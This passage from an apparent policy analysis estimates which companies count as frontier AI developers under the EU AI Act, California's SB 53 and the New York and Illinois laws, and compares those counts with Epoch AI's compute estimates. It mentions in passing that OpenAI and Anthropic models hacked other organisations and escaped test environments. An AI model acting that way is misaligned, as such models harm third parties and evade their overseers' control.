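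The filter works better on this list than on the Seoul list, mostly because the small European companies had never promised to publish a framework. All seven companies that pass it also signed the Seoul pledge, whose main promise was to publish one. The filter therefore depends heavily on that earlier pledge, and it again excludes Mistral.

A published framework also doesn't show that a company wrote it for the code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares five companies' frameworks with the code's measures. OpenAI's version dated from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, before the final code came out. Meta's was dated 14 July, four days after the code came out, and Meta refused to sign. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* had already matched passages from the public documents of more than a dozen companies, including Meta,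 to the safety measures in a draft of the code. This comparison was not meant as a judgement on whether any of the companies complied with the law.

This looseness is partly an advantage for a headcount. Counting developers by published frameworks instead of signatures adds Meta, which is missing from the official roster, but it also adds G42 and Naver.

A document that refers to the code directly is stronger evidence that a company thinks the safety chapter applies to it. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI produced one in July 2026, shortly before enforcement began, describing how its safety, security and transparency work fits the code. Looking for such a document would be more useful for Amazon, Microsoft or Mistral, because few readers would have needed one to identify OpenAI as a frontier developer.

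The AI Office is in a much better position than outsiders because it receives the notifications and the unredacted frameworks, but it too depends on what companies tell it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The groups argued that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify them, including what companies say about their compute use.

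## Working out who is above the EU's systemic-risk threshold

A list based on the AI Act's extra duties would not depend on who signed the code, so Meta could not avoid inclusion by refusing to sign. But the law classifies models, and the duties apply to companies only as providers of those models.

### The test in order

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as a systemic-risk model if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

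Article 51 also mentions indicators and benchmarks, which the Commission can specify in delegated acts (secondary legislation that fills in or changes the details of a law). Until it does, providers only have to notify the Commission if their models meet the compute threshold, according to the Commission's 2025 guidelines. A company that matched the best models using 8 × 10^24 FLOP would fit the definition of a systemic-risk provider but wouldn't have to notify the Commission.

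The two-week period for notifying the Commission can start before the model exists. Companies plan large training runs well ahead, so under the guidelines a provider should estimate the total training compute before the main run begins, and notify then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25, and explains how the provider calculated it. The Commission may therefore know about a developer months before an outside count includes it.

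The provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. It bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is not complete. The Commission then considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold and whether the model is among the most advanced at that date. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, because it thinks such a model still poses risks that the provider has to manage. The provider's duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, but it can reverse the decision if the facts change.

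The Commission can also designate a model itself, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel that advises it, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* gives the first three as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the compute used. The annex also lists the model's types of input and output, its performance on benchmarks, and its reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A popular model could therefore qualify with much less than 10^25 FLOP.

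The European Commission's *Article 52* allows a provider to request a review of such a designation after at least six months, and only with new reasons. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider failed to notify the Commission as required. In that case, the duties apply from the date the model first met the condition, and the provider may be fined.

### What compute to include

The guidelines' general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, so a provider that merges models has to add up the compute used for each one. For example, if a provider averages two models that were separately trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold even though neither training run was.

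Later training by the same provider also counts toward the threshold, even after release, because the European Commission treats it as part of the same model's lifecycle. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP crosses the threshold after another 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. A provider just below the threshold therefore has to keep checking its total training compute, and a company can join the list of those above the threshold without starting a new model.

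The provider can leave out:

- safety tests and other evaluations
- research experiments that improved the model only through what the staff learned
- the training of auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning
- the generation of synthetic data that anyone can access

These exclusions make it risky to infer how much compute legally counts toward a model's total from a company's chips or spending, because the company may use much of its hardware on work that doesn't count.

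Providers may choose their own method of estimating. The guidelines describe two. One is the formula of 6 × parameters × tokens, and the other starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips actually reach. Take 4,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running for 80 days (about 6.9 million seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation:

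4,000 × (6.9 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The total would be about 8 × 10^24 at 30 per cent utilisation, which is below the threshold, and about 1.4 × 10^25 at 50 per cent, which is above it. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and days, but not the utilisation, could therefore misjudge whether this model is above the threshold. Chips perform operations on low-precision numbers faster, but each operation counts the same as any other, so using them does not help a provider stay below the threshold.

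The permitted error of 30 per cent also makes it harder for providers to tell whether they are above the threshold. A provider that estimates slightly under 10^25 may have used up to 1.3 × 10^25, and one that estimates slightly over may have used only 7 × 10^24. Two companies with identical models in that range could reach opposite answers in good faith.

### Models built on someone else's

A company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the result if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission uses the one-third rule as a rough indicator of such a change. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the new one is presumed to be one too.

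This can make companies that use fairly little compute systemic-risk providers. A third of 1.1 × 10^25 is about 3.7 × 10^24, so a company that uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a systemic-risk model of that size becomes a provider, although it has used less than half of the threshold amount. The original model can also be below the threshold, because its compute counts towards the new total. For example, adding 3 × 10^24 FLOP to another company's 8 × 10^24 passes both the one-third mark and 10^25.

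Counting companies like these would inflate a census that credits each organisation only with its own compute. The problem is probably small for now, since the European Commission expects few modifications to reach the mark.

### Models that are not on the EU market

The guidelines interpret "placing on the EU market" broadly, and a provider can be based anywhere. Selling access to a model online, uploading it for free download and building it into a phone app all count. So does using it internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

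A developer can train a model above the threshold and still fall outside the Act. Suppose a company in Singapore trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold, but sells access only in Asia and clearly prohibits distribution and use in the EU. It has no duties under the Act. If a Spanish firm obtains the model in Asia and builds it into an app that it sells in Spain, the guidelines treat the Spanish firm as the model's provider. A list of developers based on the Act would then include the Spanish firm, which trained nothing, in place of the Singaporean company, and the total would still look right.

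The roster would also omit a lab that uses its only large model for research before any release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models at that stage. The effect on a headcount is limited, since a developer with one large model on the EU market stays on the roster whatever it does with its others.

Outsiders may not be able to check this condition either. In a German article on possible model recalls, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) cites a report that the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU.

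### The missing official list

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published one. No notification under Article 52, successful rebuttal or designation seems to be public either. Providers send notifications through EU SEND, which keeps the information confidential according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

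OpenAI probably accepts that it has a systemic-risk model, though the evidence is indirect. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier story that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. This was an incident report rather than an Article 52 notification, but the Act requires only providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents. The evidence is not conclusive, because a company can also report voluntarily. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post.

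The AI Office must have its own working list of providers with systemic-risk models. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, gives a close to first-hand account in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, which says that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their extra duties. To send those questions, the AI Office had to decide which recipients had such models. Euractiv reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not say which companies had received requests.

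*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that requests went to more than 30 companies. That figure includes providers of ordinary general-purpose models, so it can't be used as a count of companies above the systemic-risk threshold. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) describes two sets of requests, one about the safety of the most advanced models and one about copyright and transparency. The copyright requests were aimed especially at companies that had not joined voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published summaries of their training data. A company could therefore receive a request for either of these reasons, whatever the size of its models.

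The European Commission has come closest to giving a public count in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), where it wrote, before the rules applied, that "a handful of companies" developed systemic-risk models. It did not name the companies.

Without the official list, outsiders can only list the companies they believe to be above 10^25 FLOP. Their list may wrongly include a company whose rebuttal the Commission has accepted or one that stays off the EU market, and it may omit a company whose smaller model the Commission has designated without announcing it. Outsiders cannot correct for either kind of Commission decision, so "presumed to be above the threshold" is a more accurate label than "systemic-risk providers". Even a published official list would not directly give the number of companies, because it would name models, several of which might belong to one company, and the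 confidentiality clause could leave gaps.

### Enforcement and the threshold since August 2026

The Commission has been able to accept rebuttals and designate models since August 2025. On 2 August 2026 it gained enforcement powers to demand information, evaluate models, require providers to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. These powers should eventually improve any official list, because the Commission can check what providers tell it and penalise those that fail to notify it.

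So far the reported action has been requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises press reports that the AI Office asked both companies about incidents in which their models hacked other organisations. Uuk says the Commission asked them for more details in November, including how many incidents there had been and where they had affected the EU.

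The incidents have also raised doubts about which models the Act covers. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend when models escape from test environments, probably in part because a model still in testing may not yet be on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic belong on the derived roster because of models they have already released, but the uncertainty could affect whether a new developer belongs there if its first large model is still in testing.

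The threshold is still 10^25 FLOP in the European Commission's text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026. That text shows no amendment from the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the package postponed rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category, to December 2027 and August 2028.

The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act, and Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It has already commissioned technical work from the JRC (2025), its in-house research service, which published six reports on classifying models, including one on the compute threshold. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove a company whose largest model was the size of Llama 3.1 405B from the derived roster, even if the company had not reduced its training.

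### A model estimated at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose that analysts estimate a new language model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, with a twofold margin of error. The true figure could then be anywhere from 5.5 × 10^24 to 2.2 × 10^25. If all proportional errors within that margin are equally likely, the probability that the model is above the threshold is:

log(2.2 ÷ 1) ÷ log(2.2 ÷ 0.55) ≈ 57 per cent

This probability is only slightly above 50 per cent. If the analysts' estimate covered only the main training run, and later training and private synthetic data added 10 per cent more compute, the probability would rise to about 64 per cent.

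The provider has better information than the analysts and has to act on its own estimate. The table shows what would follow if that estimate matched the bottom, middle or top of the analysts' range, assuming the model is intended for the EU market.

| Provider's estimate (FLOP) | Must it notify? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 × 10^24 | No, but it must monitor further training | No presumption, but the Commission can designate the model |
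| 1.1 × 10^25 | Yes, within two weeks | Systemic-risk model unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal |
| 2.2 × 10^25 | Yes, within two weeks | The same, with more compute to explain away |

In the middle case, the provider must notify even though a 30 per cent error could mean the true figure is only 7.7 × 10^24. Its rebuttal would have a reasonable chance of success, because the model is only 10 per cent over the threshold and took less than a third of the compute that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. The rebuttal could still fail because of benchmark results if the developer had trained the model unusually efficiently. The provider would have to meet all its duties until the Commission decided, and the public might never learn the result.

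If the provider had built on another company's model, the analysts would also need to know how much of the 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP was its own. If the original developer used 1 × 10^25 FLOP and the modifier added 1 × 10^24, the modifier used well under a third of the original model's compute and would not normally count as the provider.

A census should therefore list this developer as a possible member and give two totals, one with it and one without. It should move the developer to the definite group only if the developer publishes its compute or the model appears on an official list. An official listing would settle the legal status but would not show how much compute was used.

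## Working out who is a large frontier developer in California

California's SB 53 has a compute threshold ten times as high as the EU's and adds a revenue test, so a list of developers based on it should be shorter. The law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a "frontier developer" as one that passes the compute test and a "large frontier developer" as one that also passes the revenue test. The compute threshold is 10^26 operations, but the California Department of Technology's web page reproducing the definitions and several law firms' summaries misprint it as "1026".

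### The definition, clause by clause

The model has to be a foundation model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, gives three conditions, all of which must hold: the developer trained the model on a broad data set, designed it for generality of output, and made it adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. A carmaker that used 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold, to train a model that only drives cars would fail at least the last condition, so it would not be a frontier developer under SB 53. A company that makes only a video generator is harder to classify, because its training data may be very broad but it is debatable whether video alone is general output.

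The compute clause covers "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer can't stay under the threshold by switching to integer arithmetic. It also covers later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so an outsider checking whether a developer qualifies needs to know which model each update started from, as well as the compute figures. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 6 × 10^25 operations and then releases three updates, each of which adds 1.5 × 10^25. If each update builds on the one before, the totals are 7.5 × 10^25, 9 × 10^25 and 1.05 × 10^26, and the third update makes the company a frontier developer. If all three updates start from the base model instead, each has a total of 7.5 × 10^25 and none crosses the threshold.

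The clause does not mention synthetic training data. If a model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train, plus 2 × 10^25 to generate private synthetic data, its total would be 1.1 × 10^26 by the European Commission's method but 9 × 10^25 on the plain wording of the California law.

A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company that starts a planned run of 2 × 10^26 operations therefore counts as a frontier developer from the first day, long before an outsider could know that the model exists. If it abandons the run a tenth of the way through, it presumably stops counting, though the text doesn't specify this.

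Selling or hosting another company's model does not make a company a large frontier developer. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's almost identical definition excludes companies that only use, deploy, license or host models developed by others, or build applications on them. Microsoft, for example, sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, but it counts only if it has used more than 10^26 operations on a model of its own.

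Joint projects are harder to count. If two companies each contribute 6 × 10^25 operations to one model, neither has used enough alone to meet the threshold. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that brought New York's law into line with California's, defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert". Under that wording, the partnership would probably count as one developer and be listed separately from the two companies. The definition covers only individuals and nongovernmental organisations, so a government agency that trained its own model would not count.

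Finally, a large frontier developer must have had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, together with its affiliates. Money from investors is not revenue, and losses don't matter. Take a start-up that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations in early 2026, and whose revenue grew quickly:

| Calendar year | Revenue that year | Status that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $40 million | Not yet a frontier developer |
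| 2026 | $450 million | Frontier developer |
| 2027 | $900 million | Frontier developer |
| 2028 | – | Large frontier developer |

The start-up becomes large in 2028 because of its 2027 revenue. But if its founder also controlled a robotics company that sold $60 million of equipment in 2026, the two companies' combined revenue for that year would be $510 million, and the start-up would become large in 2027. xAI is a real example of why affiliates matter, because it combined in 2025 with the social network X, whose revenue was already well above $500 million.

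None of these clauses includes a location requirement. The Singaporean company that avoided the EU's rules by staying off the EU market would still meet California's definition if its model and revenue were large enough, although California might have difficulty enforcing the law against it.

### How the revenue test reached $500 million

The bill originally had no revenue test. The same committee's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a version in which anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer". The committee then proposed adding a threshold of $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups.

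By September the figure had risen to $500 million. The committee's September analysis lists the increase among changes meant to address opponents' concerns, along with removing independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the law. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the thresholds more favourably, as a way to cover the largest developers and the most dangerous models without burdening smaller companies.

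Because of the increase, companies that pass the compute test and have revenue between $100 million and $500 million do not have to publish a safety framework or send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They must still publish a basic transparency report for each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, and they must not make false statements about catastrophic risk.

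Such a company could plausibly exist, because investors can pay for a training run that sales could not. On H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, 10^26 operations take:

10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 70 million chip-hours

At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that much compute would cost about $140 million. A well-funded laboratory with no product could afford it and remain in the lower tier for years. The lower tier is therefore the better starting point for counting frontier developers, because a company's revenue doesn't show what it trains. But there is less public evidence about developers in the lower tier, because they don't have to publish a framework.

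### Why there is no public register

SB 53 does not require developers to register, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in its comparison of three states' laws, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

California could compile a list of large frontier developers from documents it receives. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The agency must restrict access to these summaries, and the law exempts them from public-records requests. The law also exempts incident reports, which come from frontier developers of any size.

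From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form, so the public will get only totals. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published on Public.Law, imposes the same limits on the Attorney General's annual reports about whistleblowers. Neither report would necessarily reveal even the number of developers, because one company might account for several incidents or whistleblowers and another for none.

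A new law, AB 1405, will create a state registry of AI auditors, but California will still have no registry of large frontier developers.

### Frameworks as a substitute

The most useful public evidence is the framework that each large frontier developer must publish on its website. Anthropic published one for the California law in December 2025, and reports of one from OpenAI followed in May 2026. The evidence is less direct for other companies. The law does not require a separate document, so a company can use an existing safety framework if it covers the required subjects.

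These ten subjects offer a way to check whether a company probably wrote or revised its document with the statute in mind. Some, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, were common in frameworks before the law. Others are more distinctive. A framework has to explain how the developer manages risks from using a model internally, including the risk that the model gets around oversight, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. After any material change to the framework, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. A company that has begun to do all this is probably following a statute, although it could be New York's, which has nearly the same list.

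Even a framework that mentions SB 53 does not prove that the law covers the company. Failing to publish a required framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, while publishing one unnecessarily has little downside, so a company near either threshold has good reason to publish early. It may also want to reassure customers or prepare for a larger training run. Anthropic, for example, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The law may still cover Anthropic because of one of the remaining models or a training run in progress, but its framework doesn't show which.

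A company that hasn't published a framework may be a large frontier developer that is breaking the law, or it may be in the lower tier. Transparency reports could in principle reveal companies in that tier, but a developer may put the required information in a model card, a document that accompanies many releases, including those of much smaller models. The required information includes the release date, the languages and the intended uses, but not the training compute.

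Companies' political positions are even weaker evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reported that OpenAI had asked for a tougher version of a law it once opposed. This is consistent with OpenAI being subject to the law, but companies can also lobby over laws that don't apply to them.

### How many companies there are

Published estimates conflict. Brookings counts about five to eight companies, which is hard to reconcile with its own claim that no current model meets the threshold.

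The United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* applies the two tests together and says they captured only three models, from developers like OpenAI and xAI. If so, at least one of Brookings's claims was wrong at that time, because some models had passed the threshold and no more than three developers had trained them. Brookings's figure of five to eight could be right only if several other companies had larger runs under way. The centre's account also wrongly includes powers for the Attorney General and fines of up to $10 million, which legislators had removed from the final bill. These errors suggest that the account was based partly on an earlier draft, but they don't affect its count of models, because the compute threshold stayed the same throughout.

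*Big tech, meet big oversight*, the law firm McDonald Hopkins' summary of the Illinois law, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies likely to meet the same thresholds there, but gives no compute figures.

One way to list the large frontier developers under California law is to start with the twelve companies that METR recorded as having a published framework in December 2025. Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver can be removed because there is no good evidence that any of them has used 10^26 operations on a model. The other eight are candidates, and all of them pass the revenue test, though xAI does so with X's revenue included.

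| Company | Sources that name it | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Brookings, United States Studies Centre, McDonald Hopkins | For the California law, reported May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Brookings, McDonald Hopkins | For the California law, December 2025 |
| Google | Brookings, McDonald Hopkins | General |
| xAI | United States Studies Centre | General |
| Meta | Brookings | General |
| Microsoft | Brookings | General |
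| Amazon | None | General |
| NVIDIA | None | General |

The case is stronger for OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google than for the other four companies. The United States Studies Centre connects two companies, OpenAI and xAI, with models above the threshold, and Anthropic has a framework written for the law. Google's inclusion depends on two sources that may both have relied on its reputation. A cautious count is therefore four likely large frontier developers and four possible ones. The combined total of eight happens to match Brookings's, but not all the names come from Brookings, and better compute estimates could change any company's classification.

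This method also misses any company that has never published a framework. Alibaba, for example, easily passes the revenue test, so its status depends on how much compute it has used.

### The review of the definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature whether and how to update the statute's definitions. Under the statute's goals for these updates, "frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are "themselves at the frontier", and "large frontier developer" to those that are well resourced. A company that trained one model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and then fell years behind would still meet the current definition of a frontier developer, even though it would no longer be at the frontier.

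In its review, the department must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and follow a federal definition where that would suit the law's purposes. It must also consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. The remaining criteria are whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

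Anyone making a list most needs a definition that outsiders can check, and the present one meets that criterion only in part. Listed companies report their revenue in their accounts, but private companies need not publish theirs, and hardly any developer now publishes its training compute. The criterion also conflicts with the aim of letting developers know early whether they will be covered. Outsiders can test a model's capabilities once it is released, but nobody can measure them before training. Compute can be planned in advance, though only the developer sees the plan. Combining a compute threshold with an official register would avoid much of this conflict, because developers would do the calculation themselves and the public could at least see which ones had declared that they were over the threshold.

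The department stopped accepting comments at the start of June 2026. Its notice allows it to publish the responses with the respondents' names, which could show how some companies interpret their own status. The state's tracker for *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* showed no filed report in August 2026. Only the legislature can change the definitions, even after the report is filed. The July version of the bill would have let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, but the September amendments replaced that power with this annual review.

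Other proposals could make the thresholds less important. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, includes the choice of which companies such policies should cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages risk for years. This guide, at least, treats the scope as unsettled.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, goes further by proposing baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". The summary of the proposal gives no compute or revenue threshold. If the legislature adopted this literally, nobody could infer anything about the size of a company's models from the fact that California's safety rules apply to it. However, the press release may be worded more loosely than the bill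 that follows. The proposal also calls for independent testing during and after training, which could give someone outside the company information about its largest training runs.

Any such change is some way off, because the recommendations came out seven weeks after the governor's deadline for signing the 2026 session's bills. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) gives that deadline as 30 September.

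### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly the same definitions as California's law, and they will produce the filings that California's does not. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the three laws and describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Latham & Watkins call their thresholds "materially identical".

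New York originally defined large developers by their spending on compute. According to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*, a large developer was one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. A distilled model, which is trained on a larger model or its outputs to get similar capabilities, counted as a frontier model if its compute cost more than $5 million. The well-funded laboratory with no product would have met this test, since a single run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million at the price assumed above. So would a company that spent $25 million on each of five distilled models, even though each took only about 1.8 × 10^25 operations. California's definition would place the laboratory in the lower tier and exclude the distiller. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More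 Closely with California* explains that New York has since replaced its spending test with California's revenue test.

The remaining differences are small. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and Illinois's has a similar condition. New York also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium, and accredited colleges in the state when they do academic research. If Columbia University trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for research, New York would exempt it, but California's definitions have no such exception. No company is known to come under one of the three laws but not the others. Any large frontier developer that offers its model online throughout the United States should come under all three.

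From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. An office in the Department of Financial Services must publish a list of the companies that have filed. This would be the first official list based on these thresholds, and it should also identify nearly all of California's large frontier developers because the two states' definitions match.

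The statements should help settle whose name to count. Each must give every name the developer does business under and, if the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5 per cent. The law excludes only the contact details from the published list, so the office could include these names and owners too.

The list will omit some large developers and include some companies that no longer qualify. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. Companies renew their statements every two years unless something material changes, so one whose revenue has fallen below the threshold may stay on the list for a while. Companies in the lower tier will not appear.

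Illinois requires an annual disclosure statement, also from January 2027. From 2028, large frontier developers there must hire an independent auditor each year and publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. An audit report is better evidence than a framework because an outsider has checked the company's compliance with the law. But since the audit is about compliance, the auditor may accept the company's own statement that it is over the threshold.

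## Counting developers by estimated training compute

Until New York publishes its list, the nearest thing to a census is Epoch AI's list of 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. These models come from twelve organisations.

### Where Epoch AI looks

Epoch AI searched recent releases from leading labs, the top of benchmark tables and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a public repository. It reviewed all recent releases from seven companies it knew had enough hardware for very large training runs: ByteDance, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. It briefly checked the other developers in its database.

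To find lesser-known developers, Epoch AI used test scores. It took the lowest score among three models that it already placed at or above 10^25 FLOP (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra) and looked for other models that matched or beat it. For Chinese developers, it also used two leaderboards that focus on China, CompassRank and CompassArena, and examined every model that ranked above those just under the threshold, such as 01.AI's Yi-Lightning and Meta's Llama 3 70B.

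This search is good at finding large models that work well. It could miss a company that used 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a disappointing model, unless that company was one of the seven, and it could also miss a company that never released its model. Some evidence suggests that it misses few published models. When Rahman and colleagues built their earlier list of models above 10^23 FLOP, a separate search of the academic literature found none that their other methods had missed. Missing information was a bigger problem for them. Besides the 81 models they could confirm were above 10^23 FLOP, they had another 86 that might have been but lacked confirmed training details.

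### How a model gets its number

When a developer has not reported its training compute, Epoch AI prefers to estimate it from parameters and tokens rather than from hardware, because the hardware method usually requires guessing the hardware's utilisation.

Sometimes the only clue is money. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the chip price and speed assumed earlier for California's threshold, $30 million buys 15 million chip-hours:

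15 million × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 ≈ 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI estimates that training the model took between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The range is wide because a training cost of "a few tens of millions" could mean $20 million or $80 million, and nobody outside Anthropic knows what it paid per hour for computing time.

When a developer discloses almost nothing, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, which tend to rise with compute. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known compute, then reads off the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks.

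Training methods improve, so a recent model needs less compute than an old one to reach the same score. Epoch AI allows for this by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This correction becomes less effective as methods keep improving, and Epoch AI declined to use the technique for Gemini 2.0 Pro because the result would probably have been too high. It also excluded reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which do a lot of extra computation while answering. The curves are also almost flat near the top, so on a benchmark that models have nearly solved, a difference of one or two points can correspond to a large difference in compute.

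Video generators have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, whose reported compute was slightly under 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI included OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 because people preferred their output to Movie Gen's and both companies had more than enough hardware. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models above the threshold.

### Twelve organisations

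The table groups the 33 models by developer and gives the highest estimate for each.

| Organisation | Models | Highest estimate (FLOP) | Main evidence for that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 (GPT-4.5) | Benchmark scores |
| Google | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) | Hardware and benchmark scores |
| Anthropic | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (Claude Opus 4) | Comparison with other models |
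| xAI | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 (Grok-3) | Hardware and training time |
| Meta | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 (Llama 4 Behemoth, unfinished) | Parameters and data |
| Zhipu | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 (GLM-4-Plus) | Benchmark scores |
| Mistral AI | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 (Mistral Large 2) | Hardware, an earlier model and benchmark scores |
| Inflection AI | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 (Inflection-2) | Company's own figure |
| ByteDance | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 (Doubao-pro) | Parameters and data |
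| NVIDIA | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 (Nemotron-4 340B) | Parameters and data |
| Aramco | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Metabrain) | Parameters and data, low precision |
| Huawei | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 (Pangu Ultra) | Parameters and data |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic account for 19 of the 33 models, so the number of models is a poor guide to the number of developers. Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, is the least expected developer on the list. Microsoft is not on it, even though Epoch AI reviewed all its recent releases.

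Grouping the models by organisation was fairly easy here because Epoch AI had already left out further releases built on the same model, such as someone else's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 405B. But in a summary of its data from September 2026, Epoch AI uses "SpaceXAI" and "Meta Superintelligence Labs" for two developers that the older list calls xAI and Meta. Merging the two sources without matching these names would count both developers twice and give a total of fourteen organisations.

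### The count in late 2026

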